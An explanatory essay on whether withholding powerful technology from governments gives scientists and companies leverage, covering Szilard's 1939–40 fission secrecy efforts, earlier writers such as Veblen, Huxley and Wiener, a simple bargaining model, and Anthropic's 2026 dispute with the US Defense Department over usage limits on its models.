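# Withholding powerful technology from the state: whether it gives scientists and technologists leverage, and the case against it

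## What does it mean to withhold a tool from the state?

Withholding a technology from the state means deliberately keeping a tool, the knowledge behind it, or the labour to build it from a government that wants it. Scientists, engineers and companies have done this to foreign enemies and to their own governments, usually because they feared that officials would use the tool to kill or control people. Often that government is a coercive state, one that rules or threatens others mainly by force and is only weakly bound by courts, elections and law. But Americans have also withheld technology from the US government.

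In March 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee with a guest appointment at Columbia University, faced the choice in about its simplest form. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, he and his colleague Walter Zinn found that splitting uranium released about two neutrons for each one absorbed. Those neutrons could in principle split further nuclei, starting a chain reaction that might make a bomb possible. Szilard could publish the measurement in a journal, where other physicists would check it and credit him with it, or he could keep it secret. He had already warned the French physicist Frédéric Joliot in a February letter, which survives in their correspondence, that such bombs would be dangerous in general and particularly "in the hands of certain governments". Enrico Fermi, who was running similar experiments in the same building, wanted to publish. Both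 men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi took caution to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard, by his own account in *The Intellectual Migration*, took it to mean assuming that one would happen.

In *Rogue Science*, the law professor Gregg Bloche (2003) points out that the norms of science govern how researchers work, for instance by requiring them to report data accurately and to describe their methods so that others can repeat the work. These norms do not cover how the results are used, and Bloche finds no ethical or legal consensus that limits research because of its destructive uses. Scientists who withhold a tool from the state are therefore acting on their own judgement of the government and of the tool, which may not exist yet.

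### Four forms of withholding

People can withhold knowledge by not publishing it. The editors of *Physical Review*, an American physics journal, held papers relevant to the atomic bomb until 1946 because they feared that German scientists would use them, according to APS News (2024), a publication of the American Physical Society. People can also withhold their labour, individually or as a whole staff. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to leave Project Maven, a US Defense Department AI project. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites this case to show what AI workers can do together.

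Neither form of withholding gives the builder anything new. The physicist has the same knowledge as before, the engineer has the same skills, and there is no device for anyone to use, sell or steal. Both may well be worse off. Szilard thought that young physicists without a reputation would give up so much by not publishing that somebody ought to pay them for it.

Under retention, the builder makes the tool and keeps control of it. John Napier, the mathematician who invented logarithms, experimented with a new kind of artillery, saw how destructive it was and kept the details to himself. A company would do something similar if it trained a powerful AI model and let only its own staff use it.

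Conditional supply means delivering the tool for some uses and refusing it for others. The builder can write the limits into a contract or build them into the product, so that an AI model, say, declines certain requests. The current example is Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, which supplied the Defense Department but would not agree to two uses: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writes that the company's contracts had never included either. (The Department of War is a secondary name that the Defense Department now uses.)

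Retention and conditional supply both leave the builder with a working tool. The builder can offer it, but a government could seize it or a thief could steal it. The builder also has a power that other people may have reason to worry about.

### Denying a capability and bargaining over conduct

People who withhold a technology from the state may want to deny it the capability altogether, or they may want to bargain, letting the state have the tool if it behaves differently. It is hard to say whether withholding "works" without knowing which they want. Leverage, the ability to change what a government does by threatening to withhold a tool or offering to supply it, applies only to bargaining. Szilard had no use for leverage against Germany, since it is hard to imagine a promise from Hitler's government that would have persuaded him to hand over his measurements.

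Denial requires only that the state lack the capability for as long as it matters, and it works best if the state never learns that the capability exists. For a bargain to work, the government has to know about the tool and want it more than the conduct it would have to give up. It also has to believe that it will get the tool if it accepts the terms, and only then. Non-publication is therefore well suited to denial but poorly suited to bargaining. Conditional supply is better suited to bargaining than to denial, since the state already has the tool for some purposes and may find ways to stretch those purposes to cover prohibited uses.

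In 1940, scientists at Columbia successfully withheld a finding from Germany. Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs almost no neutrons, which made it a suitable material for a nuclear reactor, and a senior colleague asked Fermi to keep the figure secret. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. He says only that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, but the German programme did lack a fact it needed. German policy did not change as a result, and nobody had asked Germany to change it.

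Anthropic has pursued both aims at once, denial towards China and bargaining towards the United States. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Denial works only if those firms can't find something as good elsewhere, regardless of Beijing's policies. Anthropic wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon, but on two conditions. That attempt to bargain failed, and Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) describes an impasse after months of negotiation.

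Bargains sometimes succeed. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to restrict the publication of some unclassified research on national security grounds. The presidents of MIT, Caltech and Stanford threatened to refuse federal contracts that would have let Defense Department reviewers restrict publication. Reagan relented, Bloche writes, and a 1985 directive left fundamental research free of such restraints. The universities had also lobbied officials and could cite a National Academy of Sciences report that found academic research was a small part of the technology reaching the Soviet Union, so it is hard to tell how much the threat contributed. The presidents wanted to change the terms of the research, not to keep it from the Defense Department.

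A single act can serve both aims, each against a different government. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper on how to make a reactor work, sent it to *Physical Review* and asked the editors to delay printing it. This kept the paper from Germany. *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding* treats the delay as a way to get money from Washington as well.

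Some people refuse because they want no part in what the state is doing, not because they hope to deny it a tool or bargain with it. After Hiroshima, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener declined to send one of his old papers to a researcher at an aircraft company, though he admitted that the man could get it with enough effort. Such a refusal may be right, and may satisfy the person who makes it, without affecting the state. Wiener's should not count as a failed attempt at leverage, since he knew that withholding the paper gave him none.

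### What withholding is not

A safety moratorium stops work for everybody because the work itself looks dangerous. In the 1970s the biologist Paul Berg called for a temporary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genes from one kind of organism into another. He and others feared that an altered bacterium could infect people in the laboratory and spread, whichever government the scientists lived under. Szilard, by contrast, meant to continue his experiments. Under his 1939 scheme, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would have kept exchanging manuscripts privately while withholding them from the dictatorships.

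Arms-control treaties are promises between governments. Bloche notes that the treaties on biological and other weapons bind states and do not hold scientists personally responsible for research that helps develop a banned weapon. In an extreme case in 1946, a British military tribunal convicted two German executives who had sold the poison gas Zyklon B to their government knowing that it would use the gas to kill prisoners. But Bloche, writing in 2003, knew of no conviction for research alone. A treaty may also outlast the people who negotiated it, whereas a private decision to withhold a technology lasts only as long as its builder sticks to it.

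A government that classifies research keeps the knowledge for itself and away from others. This differs from non-publication, though the two are easy to confuse because the paper goes unpublished either way. American physicists censored their own work on fission in 1940 after the government declined to do it for them. An admiral suggested that they impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

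Whistleblowing differs from withholding because it discloses information instead of holding something back. An engineer who refuses to work on a surveillance system is withholding her labour, and she might also blow the whistle by sending the system's specifications to a newspaper.

Someone who withholds a tool does not pretend to deliver it, whereas a saboteur delivers it, or pretends to, and secretly spoils it. Bloche mentions, without endorsing, accounts that the physicist Werner Heisenberg sabotaged the German bomb programme in this way. Withholding and sabotage can look alike to the user, because a tool that refuses in the middle of a military operation is as useless at that moment as a broken one.

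In March 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which bars a supplier's products from certain federal contracts on security grounds. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that a district court ruled for the company in August because it read one statute as requiring a bad motive and found none in Anthropic's conduct. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other statute, which it read as requiring no hostile intent. It held that the Department could reasonably fear that a model would not cooperate during active operations. One judge dissented, and Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). If the ruling stands, a supplier can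 be excluded for an openly stated limit on its product as well as for a hidden defect.

### What a government can do when a builder refuses

Governments want these tools because the tools could give them an advantage over enemies or over their own populations. Szilard told the British government in the 1930s that a chain reaction might yield explosives many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Claude in American defence and security agencies. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. On domestic use, Amodei argues that AI could assemble a picture of any person's life from scattered records of their movements, web browsing and associations,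 which the US government can already buy without a warrant.

When a builder withholds a tool, the government can accept the builder's terms, in which case the bargain has succeeded. Otherwise, it can go without the tool, find a substitute or compel the builder to supply it.

The aim of withholding a technology is to leave the government without it, but a government can also deprive itself. In October 2026, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling on Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that their filing cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities, as an example of what the government could lose through the exclusion. The officials were arguing against the designation, so they had every reason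 to emphasize its harms.

Substitution means that the state gets the same capability from another supplier or through its own work. The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) reports that a senior official told Axios in February 2026 that negotiating individual uses with Anthropic was not practical and that OpenAI, Google and xAI had been more willing. Harris and Cho write that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. Even an imperfect substitute can undermine the withholding of a tool. The German measurement of carbon was also a substitute, and it failed to do so only because it was wrong.

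Compulsion means using law, penalties or violence to force builders to hand over a tool or to work. It is mainly available to governments that have the builder within reach. Szilard had little to fear from Berlin once he was in New York, but a company in San Francisco cannot ignore Washington. Ford (2026) reported in *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* that military officials threatened during the Anthropic talks to use Cold War-era legislation to force the company to comply. Amodei names the law as the Defense Production Act. Officials can probably take a finished tool more easily than they can compel labour, since they can seize a machine but cannot easily make an unwilling scientist have a good idea.

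The supply chain risk designation is harder to classify. The Trump administration defended it as a national security measure, which would mean the state has chosen not to use a product it does not trust. The former officials see it as punishment for a disagreement about how the product may be used. If they are right, it is a form of compulsion, aimed at Anthropic and any other company considering setting limits.

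### Three objections

Critics object that withholding is unstable, because one builder who supplies the state can undo the restraint of all the others. Joliot told Szilard in April 1939 that he agreed with a pact in principle, but that it would be effective only if it covered every laboratory capable of working on the question. Critics also object that withholding concentrates power in the builders, who under retention or conditional supply keep a capability they consider too dangerous to give a government freely. Their third objection is that the builders are accountable to nobody, since no voter or legislature chose Szilard or Amodei to decide what a state may have. Amodei himself writes that military decisions belong to the Department of War and not to private companies.

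## Why might withholding give the builders leverage?

A government that wants to watch, control or kill people in large numbers needs equipment and people who can design and maintain it. If only a few people can do this work and they all refuse, the government may have to negotiate with them. Four writers made most parts of this argument between 1921 and 1971, but none of them made all of it. The two who thought hardest about whether engineers and scientists would act as a group doubted that they would.

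### What the four writers wanted to withhold

In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the American economist Thorstein Veblen described how engineers could halt the country's industry with a general strike, which he called a "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency". They would withhold their labour from absentee owners (roughly, people who own factories, mines or shares without doing the industrial work themselves). The strike would last until the owners lost their property rights, and a council of engineers would then run industry and transport. Veblen aimed the strike at business, not the state, but he remarked that war had also become largely a matter of technology, both in the fighting and in the supply of armies. If so, engineers might be able to stop an army with a similar strike.

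The novelist Aldous Huxley was more concerned with governments. In *Science, Liberty and Peace* (1947), an essay that Martin, in *The vision of Aldous Huxley*, dates to 1946, he hoped that scientists and technicians would refuse, as a matter of conscience, to work on any project meant to destroy or enslave people. He wanted to make war less likely and to stop adding to the power that a few people hold over everyone else. Basic research lay outside the refusal, because Huxley thought that a researcher cannot foresee what others will do with the results. (Szilard, who in 1939 foresaw quite clearly what others might do with his neutron measurement, would have been a hard case.)

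Huxley also thought that refusal was not enough. He wanted scientists to build tools that small owners and cooperatives could run themselves, such as wind turbines, solar mirrors and better batteries. He considered atomic power politically undesirable because it would always require large, elaborate plants, which favour central control.

In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) withheld his own ideas from the military and its contractors. The piece is a letter to a researcher at an aircraft company, which the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947 (Triclot, 2006, *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*). The researcher was working on guided missiles and wanted a paper Wiener had written for a government committee during the war. Wiener believed that such missiles could only kill foreign civilians and would protect nobody at home. He added that he did not expect to publish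 any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". He brought the letter to the attention of other scientists so that they could decide for themselves if they received similar requests.

The broadest proposal came from Jacob Bronowski, a British mathematician. According to a note printed with *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist* (1956), he had gone to Japan in 1945 as scientific deputy on a British military mission. His essay "The Disestablishment of Science" appeared in *Encounter* in 1971. In a passage quoted on the website QuoteProject, he called for a separation of science from government, "as complete as possible", in every country, and compared this to churches becoming independent of the state. Bronowski thought that no science was immune to the corruption of power, so he seems to have wanted to protect science from governments at least as much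 as to deprive governments of science.

Only Veblen describes leverage in the strict sense, with builders who stop work until the other side gives way. Huxley and Wiener ask scientists to take no part in something wrong, which would also leave the state worse armed if enough of them refused. Bronowski's separation would be permanent, so scientists could not offer to work for the government in exchange for concessions. An argument about leverage over the state has to apply Veblen's strike to the state, which was Huxley's target.

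### The argument step by step

The combined argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Modern coercion depends on tools.
2. Few people can build these tools and keep them working.
3. Those people can act together.
4. The state cannot cheaply replace them or force them to work.
5. The state must therefore bargain with them or go without.

Huxley argues that coercion depends on tools. In 1848, he writes, a sporting gun was a match for a soldier's musket, and a barricade of overturned carts and paving stones was enough protection against cavalry. A century later, no crowd could hold out against tanks and bombers, and better transport and communications had strengthened the police. People had owed much of their liberty to the inefficiency of their governments, he argues, and physicists, chemists and engineers had taken that protection away. He also counts the rotary press and the radio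 as tools of power because they let rulers persuade millions at once.

Governments and militias can coerce people with simple weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered many of their victims with machetes. But killing on that scale this way requires a huge number of people to take part, and any of them might refuse. Bombers and surveillance systems let a government do without most of these people. It then depends less on soldiers and policemen and more on whoever builds and maintains the machines. I think this is the strongest version of the premise, although Huxley does not put it this way.

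Huxley concluded that violent revolt against such machines was hopeless, and looked instead to the non-violent non-cooperation that Gandhi had organised in South Africa and India. He admitted that it might fail against an entirely ruthless opponent, but thought that people who tried it would be no worse off materially than if they had submitted. He discussed Gandhi and the scientists separately, but the method is much the same. Scientists who refuse to work are withdrawing cooperation that the government needs and that tanks do little to restore.

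Veblen is the better guide to the claim that few people can build and run the tools. He describes modern industry as interlocking processes, each of which works only if the others do. Engineers design these processes and constantly correct them, and without this attention the equipment would be "just so much junk". He estimates that a general strike of technical specialists would need only "a minute fraction of one per cent" of the population and could cripple production within a few weeks. But he offers no evidence from an actual strike of engineers, and he concedes that the industry of his day could run tolerably well despite much disruption.

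His reasoning also applies better to people who keep a system running than to people who have finished inventing something. A railway needs its engineers to keep working, whereas Wiener had already written his paper, and the aircraft company would have had little need of him once it had a copy.

Veblen thought that engineers could organise more easily than ordinary workers because there were fewer of them and they had similar training and outlooks. But he found American engineers to be "a scattering lot of fairly contented subalterns", working separately for employers who could fire them. An effective plan would need several thousand technicians across the country to cooperate, and he saw no sign that they were considering one. He also thought the public saw technicians as cranks who needed businessmen to supervise them. He therefore concluded that absentee ownership was secure for the time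 being.

Huxley's doubts had more to do with nationalism. Until a few years earlier, Germany had offered the best scientific education available, and most of the people who received it had worked for the Nazis and believed in their doctrines. He thought nationalism was almost as common among scientists in other countries as in the rest of the population. Even so, he recommended that scientists consider an oath, proposed in 1945 by the anthropologist Gene Weltfish, to use their knowledge for the good of humanity and to work with scientists of every nation. Such an oath is easy to break, but scientists could at least learn from it that others had made the same promise. This matters because a scientist who expects to be the only one refusing has little reason to think that refusing will make a difference.

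None of the four shows that a state would find it hard to replace the builders or force them to work. Wiener knew that the company could get his paper without him. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called Wiener's refusal honourable but of limited utility. He thought that less scrupulous critics had the stronger logic. Veblen's engineers faced employers who could sack them but not conscript them, whereas a government may be able to do both.

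Even builders who have leverage may use it for something other than changing the government's conduct. Veblen complained that the trade unions of his day were interested only in "the full dinner-pail", and Fenwick saw most scientists in 1947 enjoying their new prestige and higher salaries. A government that can settle a dispute with a pay rise will probably prefer that to changing its policy.

### A simple bargaining model

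A toy model helps to show how replacement and compulsion limit what builders can demand. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that a government wants a tool, and that the builders will supply it only in return for a concession, such as a limit on how the police may use it. The government's three alternatives each have a cost:

- V is its loss from going without the tool.
- S is the cost of a substitute.
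- K is the cost of compelling the builders.

These costs include political and legal trouble as well as money, and the model measures them and the concession in the same units. A government that wants to keep its costs down will never concede more than its cheapest alternative would cost:

maximum concession = the smallest of V, S and K

| Situation | V | S | K | Maximum concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
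| A rival can supply the tool and compulsion is easy | 100 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Courts make compulsion costly | 100 | 30 | 80 | 30 |
| Courts make compulsion costly and there is no rival | 100 | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| As in the second row, but the tool is ten times as valuable | 1,000 | 30 | 80 | 30 |

When compulsion costs the government 10, the builders cannot get more than 10, however much the government wants the tool. If courts raise the cost of compulsion to 80, the government's cheapest alternative is a substitute at 30, so the builders can get up to 30. If there is also no rival supplier and a substitute would therefore cost 200, compulsion is again the cheapest alternative and the builders can get up to 80.

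The last row shows why a more valuable tool does not necessarily bring more leverage. The government would now lose 1,000 by going without, but it has no reason to do so when it can buy a substitute for 30. Builders who point to how badly the army needs their product are talking about V, which matters only when it is the smallest of the three numbers. For the same reason, eliminating rivals does not help the builders while compulsion still costs 10. They first have to make the government's cheapest alternative more expensive.

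The cost of a substitute includes what the government loses while waiting for it. Suppose the government loses 10 for each year it lacks the tool, so V is 100 over ten years. A substitute that costs 10 to develop but takes two years to arrive costs 30 in total, because the government also loses 20 while it waits. If a rival had an equally good tool ready today at the same price, S would fall to 10. Builders who are a few years ahead may therefore have leverage, but it shrinks as others catch up.

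The model leaves out a government's interest in its reputation. A government that buys from many suppliers may worry that one concession will encourage the rest to make demands, so it may spend more on compelling a builder than the tool is worth. Subtracting the deterrent effect from K would account for this, but officials and builders may disagree widely about how large that effect is.

Builders can deny the state a tool altogether only if V is lower than both S and K, since otherwise the state won't go without it. None of the situations in the table meets this condition. Even with no rival supplier, a state that would lose 100 by going without the tool will accept a loss of 80 to compel the builders if they refuse every deal. A more valuable tool is harder to deny because the state will accept a larger loss to get it.

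### When the argument would hold

The builders can expect a large concession only if V, S and K are all high and the government takes their threat seriously.

The tool has to be indispensable, meaning that the government would lose a lot without it and has no other kind of tool that does much the same job. Even if every missile engineer in the world refused to build guided missiles, an air force may be able to use bombers instead.

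The builders also need everyone who could supply the tool in time to refuse, including people abroad whom the government could hire. If K is 80 and a single defector lowers S from 200 to 30, the most the rest can obtain falls from 80 to 30. The government will often be willing to pay that defector well.

The refusal must be credible. The formula gives only the most a government would concede, and the government will offer much less if it expects the builders to give in. Engineers who would lose their salaries, or a company that would lose its main customer, may not be able to hold out for long. Veblen saw a related danger in his strike. It would hurt the public as well as the owners, and could end in nothing more than "a transient period of hardship and dissension". The government will also concede little if it suspects that the builders will raise a new objection afterwards.

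Finally, the builders need protection from compulsion. Independent courts, elections, a free press, the ability to leave the country and public support can all provide some of this. Veblen thought the engineers could not set up a new order without the public's consent and the active backing of workers in transport and the main industries. In a dispute with a government, the same support would raise K, because officials would face angry voters or further strikes. K is usually much lower in a dictatorship, so builders may have the least leverage there, even if dictatorships are the governments they most want to restrain.

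### Why skills are harder to seize than documents

The builders have some protection because part of their knowledge is tacit, meaning that they use it but cannot fully put it into words. For example, a written procedure may include the instruction to heat a mixture until it is ready. An experienced chemist recognises when it is ready from its colour and texture, but could not give a complete rule for doing so. People usually learn such things by practising alongside someone who already has the skill.

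Officials who seize a document can copy it and give it to anyone. To use tacit knowledge, they need the person who has it to exercise judgement day after day. Supervisors without the skill will struggle to tell whether an experiment failed because the problem was hard or because the scientist was not really trying, so they may not know when to carry out a threat of punishment. This raises K. Tacit knowledge also raises S, because a rival team with all the documents may still need months or years of trial and error to get the same results.

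Wiener's letter covers withholding both existing work and future ideas. A government organisation already had his wartime paper, so others could request a copy there, but they could not get his future ideas that way.

Tacit knowledge gives builders only temporary leverage. They may train assistants who are willing to work for the government, and one member of a team can take much of the team's know-how to a rival. Over time, engineers also write down more of what they know or build it into machines. A government may then be able to use a finished tool without its makers, at least until the tool breaks or becomes obsolete.

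## Did physicists keep the atomic bomb from any government by not publishing?

Physicists tried twice to keep nuclear research out of print. The first attempt, in 1939, failed because a group in Paris would not join. In 1940 American physicists stopped publishing on fission, and they held back results on graphite and plutonium that would have been useful to Germany. But a Soviet physicist noticed that the articles had stopped appearing, and told Stalin that the West must be building a bomb.

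### Szilard's secret patent

Szilard began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone knew that uranium could split. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on the idea. Weart writes that scientists then had no other way to restrict how people used their work. Since patents are normally public, Szilard also persuaded the British government to keep his secret. Leo Szilard Online, a biographical website, says that the War Office rejected the patent and then accepted it in February 1936, though his later letters about it went to the Admiralty.

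Szilard's patent kept little of value from Germany. He did not know of an element that would release two neutrons for each one it absorbed, and the reactions he had in mind would not have worked. By the end of 1938 he had given up, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, according to an editor's note in *The Intellectual Migration*. He then learned that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron, and on 26 January 1939 he sent a telegram cancelling his letter.

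Szilard had also tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their work secret. In 1935 he suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected most people to think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien. They also suspected that he wanted the patents for profit.

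### Why the number of neutrons mattered

By early 1939 every physicist could read about fission, so it was too late to hide the discovery itself. But nobody had yet published the number of neutrons each fission releases, and the prospects for a bomb or a power plant depended on that number.

A nucleus absorbs the neutron that splits it, so the reaction continues only if the fission releases new neutrons. Some of these escape from the uranium, and other nuclei absorb some without splitting. Suppose that each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and that a fraction p of them go on to split another nucleus. Each fission then causes k further fissions:

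k = ν × p

If k is 1.1, the number of fissions grows about 14,000-fold in a hundred rounds, while at 0.9 the reaction dies out. Engineers can raise p by changing the size of the device or the materials in it, but they can't change ν, which is a property of uranium. The larger ν is, the more neutrons the device can lose and still sustain a reaction. The table shows the lowest p that would keep a reaction going for the estimates of ν at the time and for the value Weart gives as correct.

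| Estimate | Neutrons per fission (ν) | Share that must split another nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia, March 1939 | about 2 | 50% |
| Paris, April 1939 | 3 to 4 | 25–33% |
| Correct value | about 2.5 | 40% |

The Columbia figure made a chain reaction look barely possible. The Paris figure, which was too high, made one look much easier than it was.

The new neutrons were hard to detect because they were few compared with those physicists had to fire at the uranium to split it. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium and combined it with a block of beryllium from England to make a suitable neutron source. Using this source and a detector that Zinn had already built, the two men saw the new neutrons in a single afternoon. Counting them was harder still. Fermi and the French assumed that physicists everywhere were working on the problem, but Weart finds that only the groups in Paris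 and at Columbia were doing experiments of this kind. An agreement between the two laboratories might therefore have kept the number of new neutrons secret for a while, although neither knew this.

### Joliot's refusal

Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" When Szilard and another Columbia physicist, Isidor Rabi, asked him why, he said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

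In his February letter, Szilard told Joliot that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold results and that a cable would follow if they decided to act. He did not ask Joliot to withhold anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own work on fission and did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski concluded that the Americans had probably dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

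The Columbia physicists had sent their own papers to *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller argued for secrecy, and Fermi, who was outnumbered, agreed to ask the journal to wait. When they heard about the French paper, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard pointed out that the number of neutrons was still unpublished. He also thought Joliot would eventually have to agree to secrecy, because Columbia would be reading his results while he could not read theirs.

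On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a definite proposal. Physicists would still submit their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. In Britain, the physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support. A group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait as well.

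Joliot, Halban and Kowarski replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had already reported the Washington group's work in February. Szilard answered that the group had seen only the few neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission, which were harmless. Joliot then cabled that he thought it best to publish.

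Joliot gave his reasons in a letter of 19 April, which survives in his correspondence with Szilard. He wrote that other people were working on the problem, and that scientific journals and newspapers in several countries had already explained how much energy fission might release. He called these his only reasons, but members of his team later recalled several more, which Weart collects. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. The team wanted credit for its discoveries, partly to help raise money for nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees, or that copies passed between laboratories in four countries would stay out of German hands. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, Smyth thinks Joliot refused because *Physical Review*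 had published a letter sent in before all the Americans had joined.

Joliot's letter is the best evidence because he wrote it at the time, but he was also explaining himself to someone he had just turned down and may have preferred not to mention credit or money. The French also thought that a bomb would need tons of natural uranium and was many years away, if anyone could build one at all, while they expected nuclear power much sooner. Silence would therefore have meant giving up some of the benefit they hoped to get from nuclear power to prevent a weapon they hardly expected anyone to build.

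At Columbia the decision fell to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who chose to publish. Szilard blamed a misunderstanding. Rabi had met a physicist in Illinois who knew about the Columbia results, and took this to mean the secret was out. But the physicist had learned of them from Szilard, who had sworn him to secrecy.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French results set off official research in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union, and that Szilard had come "within an inch of success". Weart may overstate how close Szilard came, because German chemists had discovered fission, and German physicists already knew from the French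 paper of March that fission released neutrons and could have tried to count them. But the war was only five months away, and even a short delay would have made Germany start later.

### The embargo of 1940

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once the war began in September 1939. A member of the French team, interviewed for the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*, remembered the earlier period as "a kind of collaboration by publication" with Fermi. Physicists in America and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, went on publishing almost as before.

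Szilard kept pressing for secrecy. In letters to Joliot drafted in April 1940, he mentioned reports that Germany was blocking publication on uranium and working on it in secret, and he asked whether the French had changed their policy. He had already withheld his own paper on reactors, and he now persuaded Fermi's student Herbert Anderson to withhold a doctoral thesis that was in proof. When he suggested that Fermi also keep the measurement of carbon secret, Fermi lost his temper and gave way only after Pegram took Szilard's side.

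In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper about uranium-238, the common form of the metal. Turner argued that uranium-238 in a reactor would absorb neutrons and change, in a few steps, into a new element that would itself undergo fission. That element, now called plutonium, was used in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, wrongly implying that officials were organising the withholding of papers. Turner then asked *Physical Review* to delay publishing his paper.

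Three weeks later the journal published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons, the first step in the process Turner had described. The two men had not seen that their work had anything to do with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. The mistake exposed a weakness in leaving secrecy to each author, since authors can't withhold a dangerous result if they don't recognize it as dangerous.

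Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile found a better method. He proposed a censorship committee within the National Research Council, a body attached to the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, Weart to about the beginning of June. Breit then wrote to journal editors. An editor who was unsure about a paper sent it to Breit, who circulated it to a small group of physicists and told the editor the group's decision. The group let harmless papers through. Breit expected to publish the others eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

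Some scientists had reservations, but the editors agreed. Ernest Lawrence, who led nuclear research at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. He had changed his mind because "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". German troops were then overrunning France.

Years later, in a telephone interview with Weart (1975), *Gregory Breit*, Breit recalled giving his subcommittee the subject of isotopes because he did not want to mention uranium, and leaving Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against him.

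Breit's plan had several advantages over the 1939 scheme. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through a few editors, so Breit did not have to find and persuade each author beforehand. The French had stopped publishing, so an American who kept quiet was less likely to lose credit to a rival in Paris. And far fewer physicists still thought secrecy was absurd.

### What the embargo cost Germany

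Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, the rare form of uranium. Most reactor designs therefore include a moderator, a material whose light nuclei slow the neutrons that bounce off them. A good moderator raises p in the formula above, but one that absorbs too many neutrons lowers it. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap and plentiful, and Fermi and Anderson had kept secret their finding that it absorbs few neutrons.

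The German physicist Walther Bothe also measured carbon's neutron absorption, and in January 1941 he reported a figure more than twice Fermi's, probably because his graphite contained traces of boron or another neutron-absorbing impurity. German physicists relied on scarce heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, instead of graphite.

Halban and Kowarski, who had fled to Cambridge, made much the same mistake about carbon. But their British colleagues were exchanging information with the Americans, and physicists eventually checked Halban and Kowarski's figure against Fermi's. Bothe could not make that comparison because he had no access to the American result. This is the best evidence that withholding the measurement mattered.

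This episode does not prove that Germany would otherwise have built a reactor, and historians disagree about how much Bothe's error mattered. Some argue that German army researchers realised impurities had caused it, and preferred heavy water because purifying enough graphite looked too expensive. If so, they would have learned little from Fermi's number, though it might have made them more confident that the expense was worthwhile. A working reactor would have been only a step towards a bomb, and Heisenberg later claimed that German physicists had other reasons for not getting further.

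It is harder to judge what Germany lost by not seeing Turner's paper. McMillan and Abelson had published the first step, and a physicist who thought about fission while reading their letter could have worked out the rest. British physicists were interested in plutonium by December 1940, when Cockcroft recommended investigating it in a letter that Smyth cites. Withholding Turner's paper may have gained only a few months.

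### What the silence told the Soviet Union

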